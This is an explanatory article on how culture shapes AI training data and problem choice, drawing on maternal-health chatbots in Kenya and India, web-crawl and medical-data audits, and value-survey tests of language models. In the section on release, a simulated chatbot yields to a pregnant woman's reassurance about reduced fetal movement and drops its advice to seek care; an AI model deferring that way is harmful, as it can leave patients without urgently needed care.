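# Cultural specificity in AI training data and in the choice of problems AI is built to solve

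## Where culture enters the making of an AI system

Cultural specificity in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a system reflects the languages, countries and institutions behind it. An AI system learns from data, and people record far more data in some places and languages than in others. It is also built for a purpose that people chose and paid for. Researchers in computer science, medicine, psychology and anthropology have looked for the effects of both the data and the purpose, using methods that range from counting web pages to observing work in clinics.

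The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) warns that an AI model trained on unrepresentative language data could mistranslate a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. The model could translate her words literally into English as "thrown away water", which does not convey that the sac around the baby has torn and that she may need a hospital soon. ABC News repeated the warning in September 2026 in *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*.

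This was a warning about what could happen, and the news story describes no woman to whom it did. A comparable failure occurred in South Africa. Devex, a news organisation that covers international development, reported on a team building an HIV chatbot for adolescent girls and women. The team found that large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) did not recognise a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men.

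Part of the remedy is more text and speech. Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech available for training. In June 2026 the World Bank chose Malawi for a pilot, with Gates Foundation money, that will train models in Chichewa, according to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026). The foundation has since convened a coalition of 60 partners on language data. But a health service that runs on a language model depends on many decisions besides how to translate words, and most of them are made earlier.

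### One service, from goal to release

A hypothetical team in Malawi wants to build a phone service for pregnant women. The service answers questions a woman sends by text and refers her to a nurse or a hospital if her message suggests she is in danger. Two real services face the same decisions as this team. PROMPTS, which Jacaranda Health runs by text message, serves patients of public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a service of the same name that answers pregnant women in India over WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese.

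The team has to pick a problem before it has any data. PROMPTS began with the wrong problem, or at least one that was too narrow. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that a network of clinics set up automatic texts to remind women of their appointments, and the women wrote back to ask whether avocados were safe to eat and whether swelling was normal. Questions grew from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000, and the reminder line became an advice line. Smisha Agarwal, who directs global digital health at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the older kind of health messaging is "bounded by what a health system decides a mother should know". If the clinics had used a number that could not take replies, the reminders would still have worked, and the clinics would have had no sign that anything was missing.

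MATRI's designers chose to have it answer routine questions from vetted material, recognise symptoms that need care the same day or sooner, and keep women engaged with health information. The service does not diagnose or prescribe. Its list of risks includes domestic violence and mental-health crises as well as obstetric complications and infection. A different institution might have left domestic violence off the list as a matter for the police or the family, and enlarging the data set would not have changed that.

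Next the team must turn its goal into a target variable, the quantity that it trains the system to predict. Clinics record hospital admissions but have no column for "needs help", so the team might use admission as a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one people care about. A woman who bled at home and never reached a hospital then counts as not having needed one. MATRI avoids this problem by asking experts to grade severity on three levels: emergency now, care the same day, or no escalation. But the middle level presupposes that the patient can reach a clinic within the day. Where the journey takes longer, the same symptom might belong one level up.

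The team again relies on proxies to judge whether the service works. In a randomised pilot, women assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages over 14 days as women assigned to the older scripted system. Jha and colleagues read this as engagement, and the messages were also more often about maternal health, which supports that reading. But a woman may also write again because the first answer did not help her.

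Culture also enters through the records the system learns from. Our imagined team will almost certainly start with an existing language model, as MATRI's builders did when they used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for their controlled experiments, and so will inherit the results of somebody else's pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or images, much of it from the web. "The internet is not a representative space," E.M. Lewis-Jong, who heads the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told the Associated Press in the story that ABC News carried. The team's own records have gaps too, since clinic files leave out women who never came to the clinic and message logs leave out women without phones.

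MATRI's builders partly made up for this with retrieval. For each question, the system searches documents on Indian maternal health, and the model writes its answer from the passages it receives. This supplies local guidance without retraining the model, but the system still depends partly on English. Although the search uses the woman's original words, one of the safety checks compares an English version of her message with descriptions of dangerous symptoms. A literal translation of an idiom could cause that check to miss a symptom. Other checks might still catch the error. MATRI escalated 263 messages in its tests, 160 of them only after they had passed the first round of checks and the model had drafted a reply.

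After pretraining, post-training uses smaller, chosen datasets to shape how a model responds. The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The next step uses comparisons in which people or other models mark one answer as better than another. The example outputs depend on who writes them, and an obstetrician at a teaching hospital and a village midwife may write different ones. *SIM-UT* (2026), a study that tested medical chatbots on simulated patients, found that MedGemma, a Google model fine-tuned for medicine, answered patients by default with long clinical responses full of bullet points. This looks more like the habit of a profession than of a nation, although the study did not trace it to particular training examples.

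Grading also involves judgement. Jha and colleagues used a second language model to grade MATRI's answers, and early versions of this grader agreed with human experts only 68.3 percent of the time, partly because they marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. Clinicians often want a service that cannot examine the patient to express uncertainty.

Before release, the team will test its system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MATRI's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, experts set the correct severity level for each, and the same profiles supplied test messages in all three languages. Across the three sets, the system escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care. It escalated every immediate emergency in English but missed one in Hindi and three in Assamese. That may be a real gap between languages, but the counts are tiny and depend on how an error is defined.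 If immediate emergencies that the system escalated only as same-day cases also count as errors, the totals are five in English, seven in Hindi and six in Assamese.

Testing identical profiles in three languages can show whether the system handles Assamese worse than English, but even a bigger test of this sort would not show whether women in Assam have worries that nobody put into the profiles.

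Women also don't write the way test-makers do. Their messages to services like these are short, mix languages, and often spell Indian languages in Latin letters. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) cites tests on real maternal messages in which the Latin spelling alone lowered F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms, by up to 24 points. The loss occurred even where the model correctly identified what the woman was asking and erred only in the final classification. *SIM-UT* reports a similar result from a respiratory screening programme in India, where MedGemma sent every English conversation to the right place but was less reliable once users mixed Hindi with English. Testing only in tidy sentences would have made both systems look better than they were.

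Once an AI system is released, the institution around the software matters too. In one of *SIM-UT*'s simulated Kenyan cases, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this could be normal and dropped its advice to seek care, where a nurse might have insisted. PROMPTS sends the roughly 7 percent of messages that look urgent straight to a nurse, and 18 nurses monitor the service around the clock. Its developers consider these people the most important part of it. Agarwal cautioned in comments to NPR that such services work best where a functioning health system already exists, so a ministry that copied the software without the nurses would get a different service. Even harmless answers do not transfer well between countries. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director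 of technology, said that anyone who answered a Kenyan question about nutrition with the Nigerian answer would "get laughed out of the room".

### What researchers mean by "culture"

So far "culture" has covered a language, a country's guidelines, the habits of a profession and the reach of a clinic. Most research uses the word more narrowly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the word. The papers used a geographical region (37 of the 90), a language (35) or both (17) as a stand-in. A typical study assembles questions about one country's food or values and compares a model's answers with its answers about the United States.

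Treating a country or a language as a culture is practical because countries have survey data, languages have text, and researchers can compare scores. But it leaves out a lot, since everyone belongs to several cultures at once, including professional, religious and class-based ones, and which of them matters depends on the situation. A nurse in Lilongwe may agree more with a nurse in Leeds about what counts as an emergency than with a farmer an hour away. Adilazuarda and colleagues also observe that researchers follow Western discussions of diversity in choosing which groups to examine, and caste, which may matter more than race in an Indian clinic, tends to be left out.

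Language is no better as a proxy for culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can represent its dominant culture, but acknowledges that French then tends to mean France and not Senegal, and that an Egyptian may post opinions in English. According to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), sociologists, anthropologists and linguists still dispute how language and culture shape each other. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the sensible middle position of keeping such proxies but treating them as partial evidence. For example, a test of national trivia measures knowledge of that trivia rather than of a whole culture.

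Another label that recurs in this literature, "WEIRD", comes from psychology. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced it in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) for the Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies that supply most of psychology's experimental subjects. They argued that psychologists had generalised from these subjects to all of humanity, and that the subjects were often unusual, for example in visual perception and in their ideas of fairness. Both points matter, because a narrow sample or narrow training data does little harm where people are alike. AI researchers have borrowed the term because language models' answers to value surveys often resemble those of WEIRD populations. The label is coarse, since a rich, educated family in Lilongwe fits three of its five terms fairly well.

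### Two claims

One claim about culture and AI is that the cultural origin of training data shapes how a model behaves. A separate claim is that how people choose and frame the problems AI is built to solve reflects cultural and institutional assumptions. People who discuss bias in AI often conflate the two, but either could be true without the other.

The claim about data is enough to explain the Malawian example. People in Lilongwe and London agree that broken water matters, but a model could still garble a mention of it.

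If the imagined team had perfect data, with every pregnancy in Malawi recorded in each woman's own words and a full account of what happened to her, the mistranslation would probably disappear. The team would still have to decide what to predict. From the same records it could predict which women will miss an appointment, which will bleed heavily, which clinics will run out of blood, or which wards women avoid because of how the staff treat them. The records could support all four predictions, but they don't determine which one the team should choose. A ministry that pays for the prediction of missed appointments treats the women's behavior as the problem, while one that pays for the prediction of shortages treats the supply chain as the problem.

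The term "perfectly balanced" hides a choice of the same kind. Someone has to decide whether to balance the data by speakers, births or deaths, and a data set with equal shares for every country can still leave out whole groups within those countries.

A problem first taken up in one country can still be the right one to work on elsewhere. Heavy bleeding kills women in every country, and a team in Boston that works on it imposes nothing on Malawi. Showing that culture shapes which problems AI is built to solve therefore takes more than a list of who chose what. It takes evidence that other people with the same need would have chosen or framed the problems differently. The Kenyan women who answered their appointment reminders with questions are a single example. Research on language models has produced little of this evidence. Adilazuarda and colleagues list "aboutness", the topics that a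 culture treats as relevant, among the facets left largely unexplored by the 90 papers they reviewed.

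## Counts of where training data come from

To test whether the origin of data shapes a model, researchers first have to identify that origin, which they do with a data audit. They take a dataset, or a random sample of one, and assign each item to a language, a country or a group of patients. Then they calculate each category's share of the data and compare the shares with a reference population, such as the speakers of each language or the residents of each country.

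*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) includes an audit of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats from a website where visitors try out language models. English accounted for 458 of the conversations, or 76.3 percent, but is the language of an estimated 25.9 percent of the world's internet users. Chinese is the language of 19.4 percent of internet users, so a sample that mirrored them would have included about 116 Chinese conversations, but this one included 11. Even in a sample of 600, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The site's visitors were not representative of people online, and a developer who trains on their chats gets data that reflects those visitors' languages and questions.

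### The representation ratio

The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means that the group has data in proportion to its size.

Many developers take text for pretraining from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly archive covers two to three billion web addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English at 18.5 percent of the world's speakers, so its share of pages is 2.2 times its share of speakers. Arabic had 0.65 percent of the pages and has 4.1 percent of the speakers, a ratio of 0.16. Per speaker, the crawl therefore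 holds almost 14 times as many pages in English as in Arabic.

These numbers change a good deal depending on the reference population. The table divides the slightly older page shares that Wilson and colleagues used, first by their speaker shares and then by the internet-user shares in *Whose Facts Count?*.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio to speakers | Share of internet users (%) | Ratio to internet users |
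|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.28 | 25.9 | 1.63 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.39 | 19.4 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 0.13 |

English looks less overrepresented in training data, and Chinese more underrepresented, when each language's share of the data is compared with its share of internet users instead of its share of all speakers. For a public health service, all speakers are the fairer comparison, because people who have never used the internet also need care during pregnancy.

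Counts of the data are less reliable than counts of the people. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, counts websites instead of pages and found English on 49.7 percent of them in June 2026. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, which the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler published in August 2026, likewise finds that nearly half of the world's web addresses are in English. Mahler compares the number of addresses in each language with its number of speakers and finds that the languages of poorer countries have disproportionately few addresses, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

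*WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, gives English a far lower share of web pages, about 20 percent, with Chinese at 19 percent and Hindi at 3.8 percent. On those figures the English ratio drops to about 1.1 and the Chinese ratio rises to 1.3, so the usual complaint about English would be mostly wrong. OBDILCI relies partly on estimates, and it accounts for multilingual sites, which it puts at 15 percent of all sites, with an average of five languages each. Common Crawl's own count is the better guide to training data because models learn from the pages that crawlers collect, though OBDILCI may well be right about the web itself.

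### What the crawler sees

Common Crawl's count also has faults. An automatic detector labels each page, and according to Common Crawl it can recognise 160 languages. Pages in any other language get a wrong label or none. The published shares also count only the main language of each page. *M-GATE* (2026) warns that they probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, including Assamese, one of MATRI's three languages. Labels may improve, since Common Crawl released *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark for language detectors on web text in 109 languages, in February 2026.

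Common Crawl also configured its crawler to request English content, so a site that offers both English and Hindi may return the English version. To compensate, the organisation has added three million addresses in 130 less-represented languages to the crawler's starting points. Volunteers also contribute addresses. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, counted 67 contributors and just over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English. The crawler follows links from these addresses, so each one can bring in many pages.

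Even an accurate language label doesn't identify who wrote the page. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb-2, a large dataset of filtered web text in languages other than English. State outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 6.8 percent of the Khmer, but only 1.0 percent of the Russian and 0.2 percent of the Chinese. Russia and China publish plenty of state news, but it makes up a smaller share because they also have a great deal of other writing online. Part of the pattern may also come from which pages the crawler reached and the filters kept. A developer who tried to raise Uyghur's share of the training data by adding whatever Uyghur text is available could end up adding mostly one government's account of the Uyghurs.

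### Who builds the datasets

The widest audit of post-training datasets comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers. For *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced 3,916 public datasets by hand to their original sources, sometimes through a chain of repackaged copies. The total includes 3,717 text datasets, nearly all for post-training, 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets.

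Organisations in North America and Europe created datasets holding 93 percent of the text, 61 percent of the hours of speech and 60 percent of the hours of video. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2 percent of each. Longpre and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every country contributes equally and approaches 1 when one country contributes everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and none had changed significantly since 2013.

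Over the same years, the number of languages and countries in the datasets rose steadily. That number can rise without the distribution becoming more equal. For example, the first small dataset in Chichewa adds one language to the count, even if English gains a thousand times as much text that year.

The audit assigns each dataset to the country where the organisation that released it has its headquarters. About 69 percent of the speech and 71 percent of the video came from YouTube. If a laboratory in California compiles YouTube clips of street markets in Lagos, the audit counts the dataset as American. The 93 percent is therefore much better evidence of who decided what went into the datasets than of whose words or faces are in them. It is evidence about the choice of problems at least as much as about the origin of data.

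Wilson and colleagues examined the languages of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, in December 2025. Only about a tenth of the datasets had language labels, which uploaders mostly supply themselves. Among the labeled datasets, English-only ones made up 57 percent of the volume, and multilingual ones that include English another 30 percent. The labels covered 7,934 languages, but only 306 had any datasets in that language alone, and 97 of those had exactly one. English-only datasets accounted for 79 percent of all downloads to date but only 68 percent of those in November 2025.

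### Whose patients

Audits of medical training data examine where the patients lived. For the best-known US audit, Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz of Stanford University reviewed five years of published studies that trained deep-learning systems on diagnostic tasks. Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) presents the policy case they drew from it. Among the US studies whose patients they could locate, 71 percent used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60 percent used data only from those states, according to Stanford HAI. Thirty-four states did not appear in the data. The three states have about a fifth of the US population, so even the 60 percent figure is about three times their population share.

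For *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022), Celi, Cellini and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out 7,314 clinical AI papers from 2019, then read two random samples of 300 and noted which country each paper's data came from. The United States supplied 40.8 percent of the databases, nearly ten times its share of the world's population. China supplied 13.7 percent, a little under its share.

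Later papers cite the American figure as if it covered all 7,314 studies, but it is based on the 505 papers in the two samples that named a source. The American share was 48.8 percent in one sample and 32.7 percent in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries, so the people reading the papers may have applied the rules differently. The search was also limited to papers in English. It is safe to say that the United States comes first, since it does in both samples, but "about 41 percent" is more precise than the method allows.

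Newer counts are less uniform. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a 2026 review of public collections of abdominal scans, traced about 75 percent of them to the United States, Canada and Europe. But the data for studies of newborn deaths come mostly from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, also from 2026, counted 21 datasets from Asia, seven from Africa, and six each from Europe and North America. Researchers based in Europe and North America nevertheless wrote about 70 percent of the papers.

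The most relevant count for the imagined team in Malawi is probably the one in *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* (2026), a review of 116 diagnostic studies. Two of them, or 1.7 percent, came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's people. The median study there had 104 cases, compared with 1,114 in East Asia. The region's shortfall in studies would be even larger if measured against deaths in pregnancy, which are heavily concentrated there.

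*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) reviews the shortage of medical datasets from low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold). It cites a 2023 survey of 110 public collections of MRI scans that found none from these countries. The paper proposes that local institutions build and control their own datasets, and gives an Indian platform called MIDAS as an example. The first MIDAS release to earn a gold grade, the middle of five grades, held 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres. Several of the paper's authors work for institutions that run MIDAS, which is a reason to discount their praise for it somewhat, but the shortage they describe does not depend on the platform's merits.

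The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and it publishes a summary for most of them. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the summaries for all 168 devices authorised in 2024 to see whose data the devices relied on. Only 26 (15.5 percent) reported race or ethnicity. An earlier review of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 had found 3.6 percent, so reporting has improved but is still uncommon. The rate is higher in published research, where *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found race, ethnicity or ancestry in 35.8 percent of papers from 2020 to 2023.

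A missing entry does not show that the patients were all alike, because the company may have given the FDA details that the public summary leaves out. The figures usually describe the patients on whom the company tested the device, not those whose records trained it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that no training sample size was reported for 53.3 percent of 691 devices, let alone the sample's makeup.

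The race categories are another difficulty. Almarie and colleagues recorded race as White, Black, Asian or Other, yet companies outside the United States had submitted 57.7 percent of the 2024 devices. A hospital in Delhi could learn very little from those labels about whether a device's data included patients like its own.

### Why the data are uneven

Some of the unevenness begins with the price of going online, because people who can't get online don't write web pages. In low-income countries, a monthly five-gigabyte phone package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's budget, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that fewer than 5 percent of people in those countries had basic digital skills, such as using email or searching the web, in 2023. Crawlers also can't reach some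 text that does exist. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of AI ethics from an African viewpoint, lists both data that are inaccessible on the internet and data that nobody has collected.

But access does not explain everything. Persian has about as large a share of Common Crawl as Arabic, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that Persian lacks labelled examples, which somebody has to pay people to make. More web pages would do little to fix that shortage.

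Medical training data come from wherever records are already digital and researchers are allowed to use them. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Kaushal attributed the three states' dominance to the datasets all coming from "the Stanfords and UCSFs and Mass Generals", the academic hospitals where many of the researchers work. Easy access to data also leads to more papers in some specialties than in others. Radiology, where scans are usually already digital, supplied 40.4 percent of the papers in the count by Celi and colleagues.

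Rana and colleagues note that many low- and middle-income countries now have data-protection statutes, including India's 2023 act, but that few of these laws have explicit rules for transferring clinical research data across borders. A hospital with good records may therefore share none of them if its lawyer is cautious. Datasets also still need funding for years after collection, to correct labels, add new cases and store the data. Rana and colleagues suggest paying for this with development loans, grants and a small levy on AI-assisted tests.

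Developers change the shares again when they filter web text. Most keep their rules private, but *Apertus* (2025) gives the rules used for the open Swiss language model of that name. For 20 languages with plenty of text, including German, Arabic and Persian, its developers ranked the documents in FineWeb-2 by how closely they resembled text judged to be good, and kept the top 10 or 33 percent. For every other language, they sampled documents at random. Other developers have kept only English pages, and researchers have tested the effects of that rule by experiment.

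### From shares to behaviour

Nobody outside the companies knows the corresponding shares for most leading models, because their developers don't publish what they train on. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that private datasets may fill some of the gaps they found in public ones. Common Crawl is a reasonable guess at the raw material, but a developer may have filtered it heavily, bought other text or generated its own. Generated text is hard to assign to a country. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Wilson and colleagues note that other AI models helped produce around 40 percent of them.

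Even with full disclosure, the data alone would not show how a model behaves. Mahler concludes directly from the count of web addresses that AI models lack accuracy and nuance in the languages of poorer countries. This is plausible, but the count alone can't establish it, partly because a small share can still be a large amount. Arabic's 0.65 percent of a monthly crawl is still between 13 and 20 million pages. If the English part of the web doubled, Arabic's share would fall even though no Arabic pages had been lost, and there is no obvious reason why a model should get worse at Arabic as a result.

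A model can also use what it learned in one language to answer questions in another. This may help when an Arabic speaker asks about the dose of a common drug, but it may make the answer worse when she asks how to refuse her mother-in-law's advice.

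## Value surveys given to language models

Pollsters have long compared countries' values by asking people in each the same questions. In the early 2020s researchers began to put those questions to language models, to see which country's people give similar answers. The method relies only on the model's answers, so it works even when a developer keeps the training data secret. Most studies use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked national samples about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981.

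### From ten answers to a point on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarized the survey's results on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, chiefly security, to self-expression values, chiefly tolerance and individual choice. Western Europe and North America lie towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, while many South Asian and African countries lie towards the traditional and survival ends.

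Yan Tao and colleagues placed language models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), and later studies have used the same procedure. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes the steps in detail.

The researcher tells the model to answer as "an average human being" and to reply with only a number or a letter. The researcher then asks ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, national pride, the country's most important goals, and the qualities children should learn at home. All ten are repeated with other wordings of the instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen".

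The researcher converts the answers to numbers on scales that vary by question. "Quite happy" is a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the importance of God is rated from 1 to 10. To make the scales comparable, the researcher subtracts each question's average over all countries and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ. A score of 0 on any question then means "like the average country".

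Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores on which countries differ most (PC1), and a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences (PC2). A final rescaling matches the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. The weights come only from people's answers, and applying them to a model's answers puts the model where a country with those answers would be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, is at (3.66, 0.18), far out on the self-expressive side and near the middle of the other axis.

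Some of the questions don't apply to a language model, such as how proud it is of its nationality or whether it has signed a petition. Its answers to these can only be guesses about the imaginary person in the instruction.

### The first results

Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Joseph Henrich, who helped coin "WEIRD", gave the survey to OpenAI's GPT for *Which Humans?* (2023). The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Cultural distance from the United States accounted for about half of the variation between countries in how closely their answers resembled GPT's.

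Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models' answers to survey questions about values with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers clustered near those from English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to those of its people for 71 to 81 percent of the countries. Tao and colleagues attributed the clustering to the makeup of the training data, but all five models came from one American company, OpenAI, so the study could not separate the effect of the data from the effects of the company's other choices.

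### Does a model's home country explain its answers?

India is a good test because developers there have released many regional models, which are built or adapted for the speakers of one country or region. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these Indic models with six global ones, including GPT-4o.

None of the twelve models fell in India's quarter of the map. When the questions were in English and didn't mention India, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the Indic models were. Under some other instructions, Sarvam-M, the largest of the six Indic models, was closer to India than the United States was. But Mistral 3.1, the French model that Sarvam-M's developers had adapted, was closer still.

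Because ten questions is a small sample, Agarwal and colleagues added 94 from the Pew Research Center's international polls, all on subjects where Indians and Americans disagree. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the shares of Indians and Americans who chose it. No model's answers were significantly closer to those of Indians than to those of Americans. Sarvam-M's answers were closer to those of Americans, by 22 percent of the maximum possible.

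One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 percent of people called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17 percent in the United States. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad", an answer that 63 percent of Americans gave. On this question, the model's answers were closer to American than to Indian opinion, but much more uniform than either.

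The most informative comparisons are between an Indic model and the global model it was built from, because the two share the same pretraining. On multiple-choice questions about Indian customs, three of the four Indic models with a parent in the study did worse than the parent, and the fourth did only about three percentage points better. On questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, while its parent, Mistral 3.1, scored 61 percent. Sarvam-M gave the wrong answer, and Mistral 3.1 the right one, about a scenario in which a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

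Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the design of an earlier experiment with Indian and American writers, this time with 115 Indians. Participants wrote about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote to a boss asking for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M resembled the unaided ones only slightly more than essays written with GPT-4o did (0.575 against 0.559 on a standard measure of text similarity). For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Not all of these were Western, since one was Malala Yousafzai, who is Pakistani, but the model did suggest a barbecue to a participant who chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival.

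Another group used Sarvam-M with an added instruction that the writer was Indian. The model's first suggestions were then all Indian, but the prose still read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story".

Tests in other countries had similar results, but the evidence is weaker. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Alibaba's Qwen3 from China. Each model answered as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, 100 times each. The only question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The latest wave of the World Values Survey has no Polish data, so Slovaks stood in for Poles.

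Czolgowski and Iyasele used the Wasserstein distance to compare a model's answers with those of real people. It measures the least amount of shifting along the scale that would turn one set of answers into the other. The distance is 0 when the two sets match and 1 when every answer in one set is 1 and every answer in the other is 10.

| Model | Distance to Chinese people | Distance to Slovaks | Distance to Americans |
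|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the three models came closest to its home population. Qwen3 was furthest from the Chinese because it rated the importance of God at 7 or 8 for most of the people it simulated, while 52 percent of the Chinese gave the lowest possible rating.

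Comparing a model's distances to different countries is not entirely fair, because Chinese answers bunch at the low end of the scale and a model that always gave the same low answer could match them fairly well. A fairer test compares Bielik with Gemma 3, which is about the same size, on one population at a time. Bielik is closer than Gemma 3 by 0.057 for Slovaks, 0.026 for the Chinese and 0.005 for Americans. That order is what we would expect if a model's origin mattered a little, but the differences are small and come from a single question.

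Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different questionnaire, which scores societies on six dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Five of the eight models they tested scored closer to the United States than to China, France, India, Iran or Japan. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek differed from China's scores by an average of more than 40 points per dimension. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, both American, scored closest to Iran. Tao and colleagues had placed GPT-4 near the English-speaking countries, so the country a model seems to resemble may depend on the questionnaire. When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as French people, all eight gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones.

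Other studies do find that American and Chinese models differ. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritized autonomy and Chinese models prioritized harmony. *LLM-GLOBE* (Jivan and colleagues, 2024) found American models less collectivist than Chinese ones. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites a comparison by Fenech-Borg and colleagues in which GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, each reflected the norms of its home country.

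Most of these findings are compatible with the negative ones. A Chinese model can give more collectivist answers than an American model and still answer very differently from Chinese people. Only the ERNIE Bot result is evidence that a model resembles its home population. A model's origin may therefore shift its answers somewhat, but it is a poor guide to whose answers they will match.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

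A model's advice to users might differ from its answers to a questionnaire, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to leave her job. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents is offered work abroad. The prompts represented users from ten countries, indicated by the language of the prompt, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both.

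Two other language models rated the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with a World Values Survey benchmark for each country and found the advice on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was negative only for Japan, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

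The result for Japan is weaker than it looks because Japan's benchmark on four of the ten dilemmas is 5.00, the top of the scale, so the advice could not score above it. Jeripity Venkata recalculated the gap without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers and got −0.48, but two of the seven remaining benchmarks were still 5.00.

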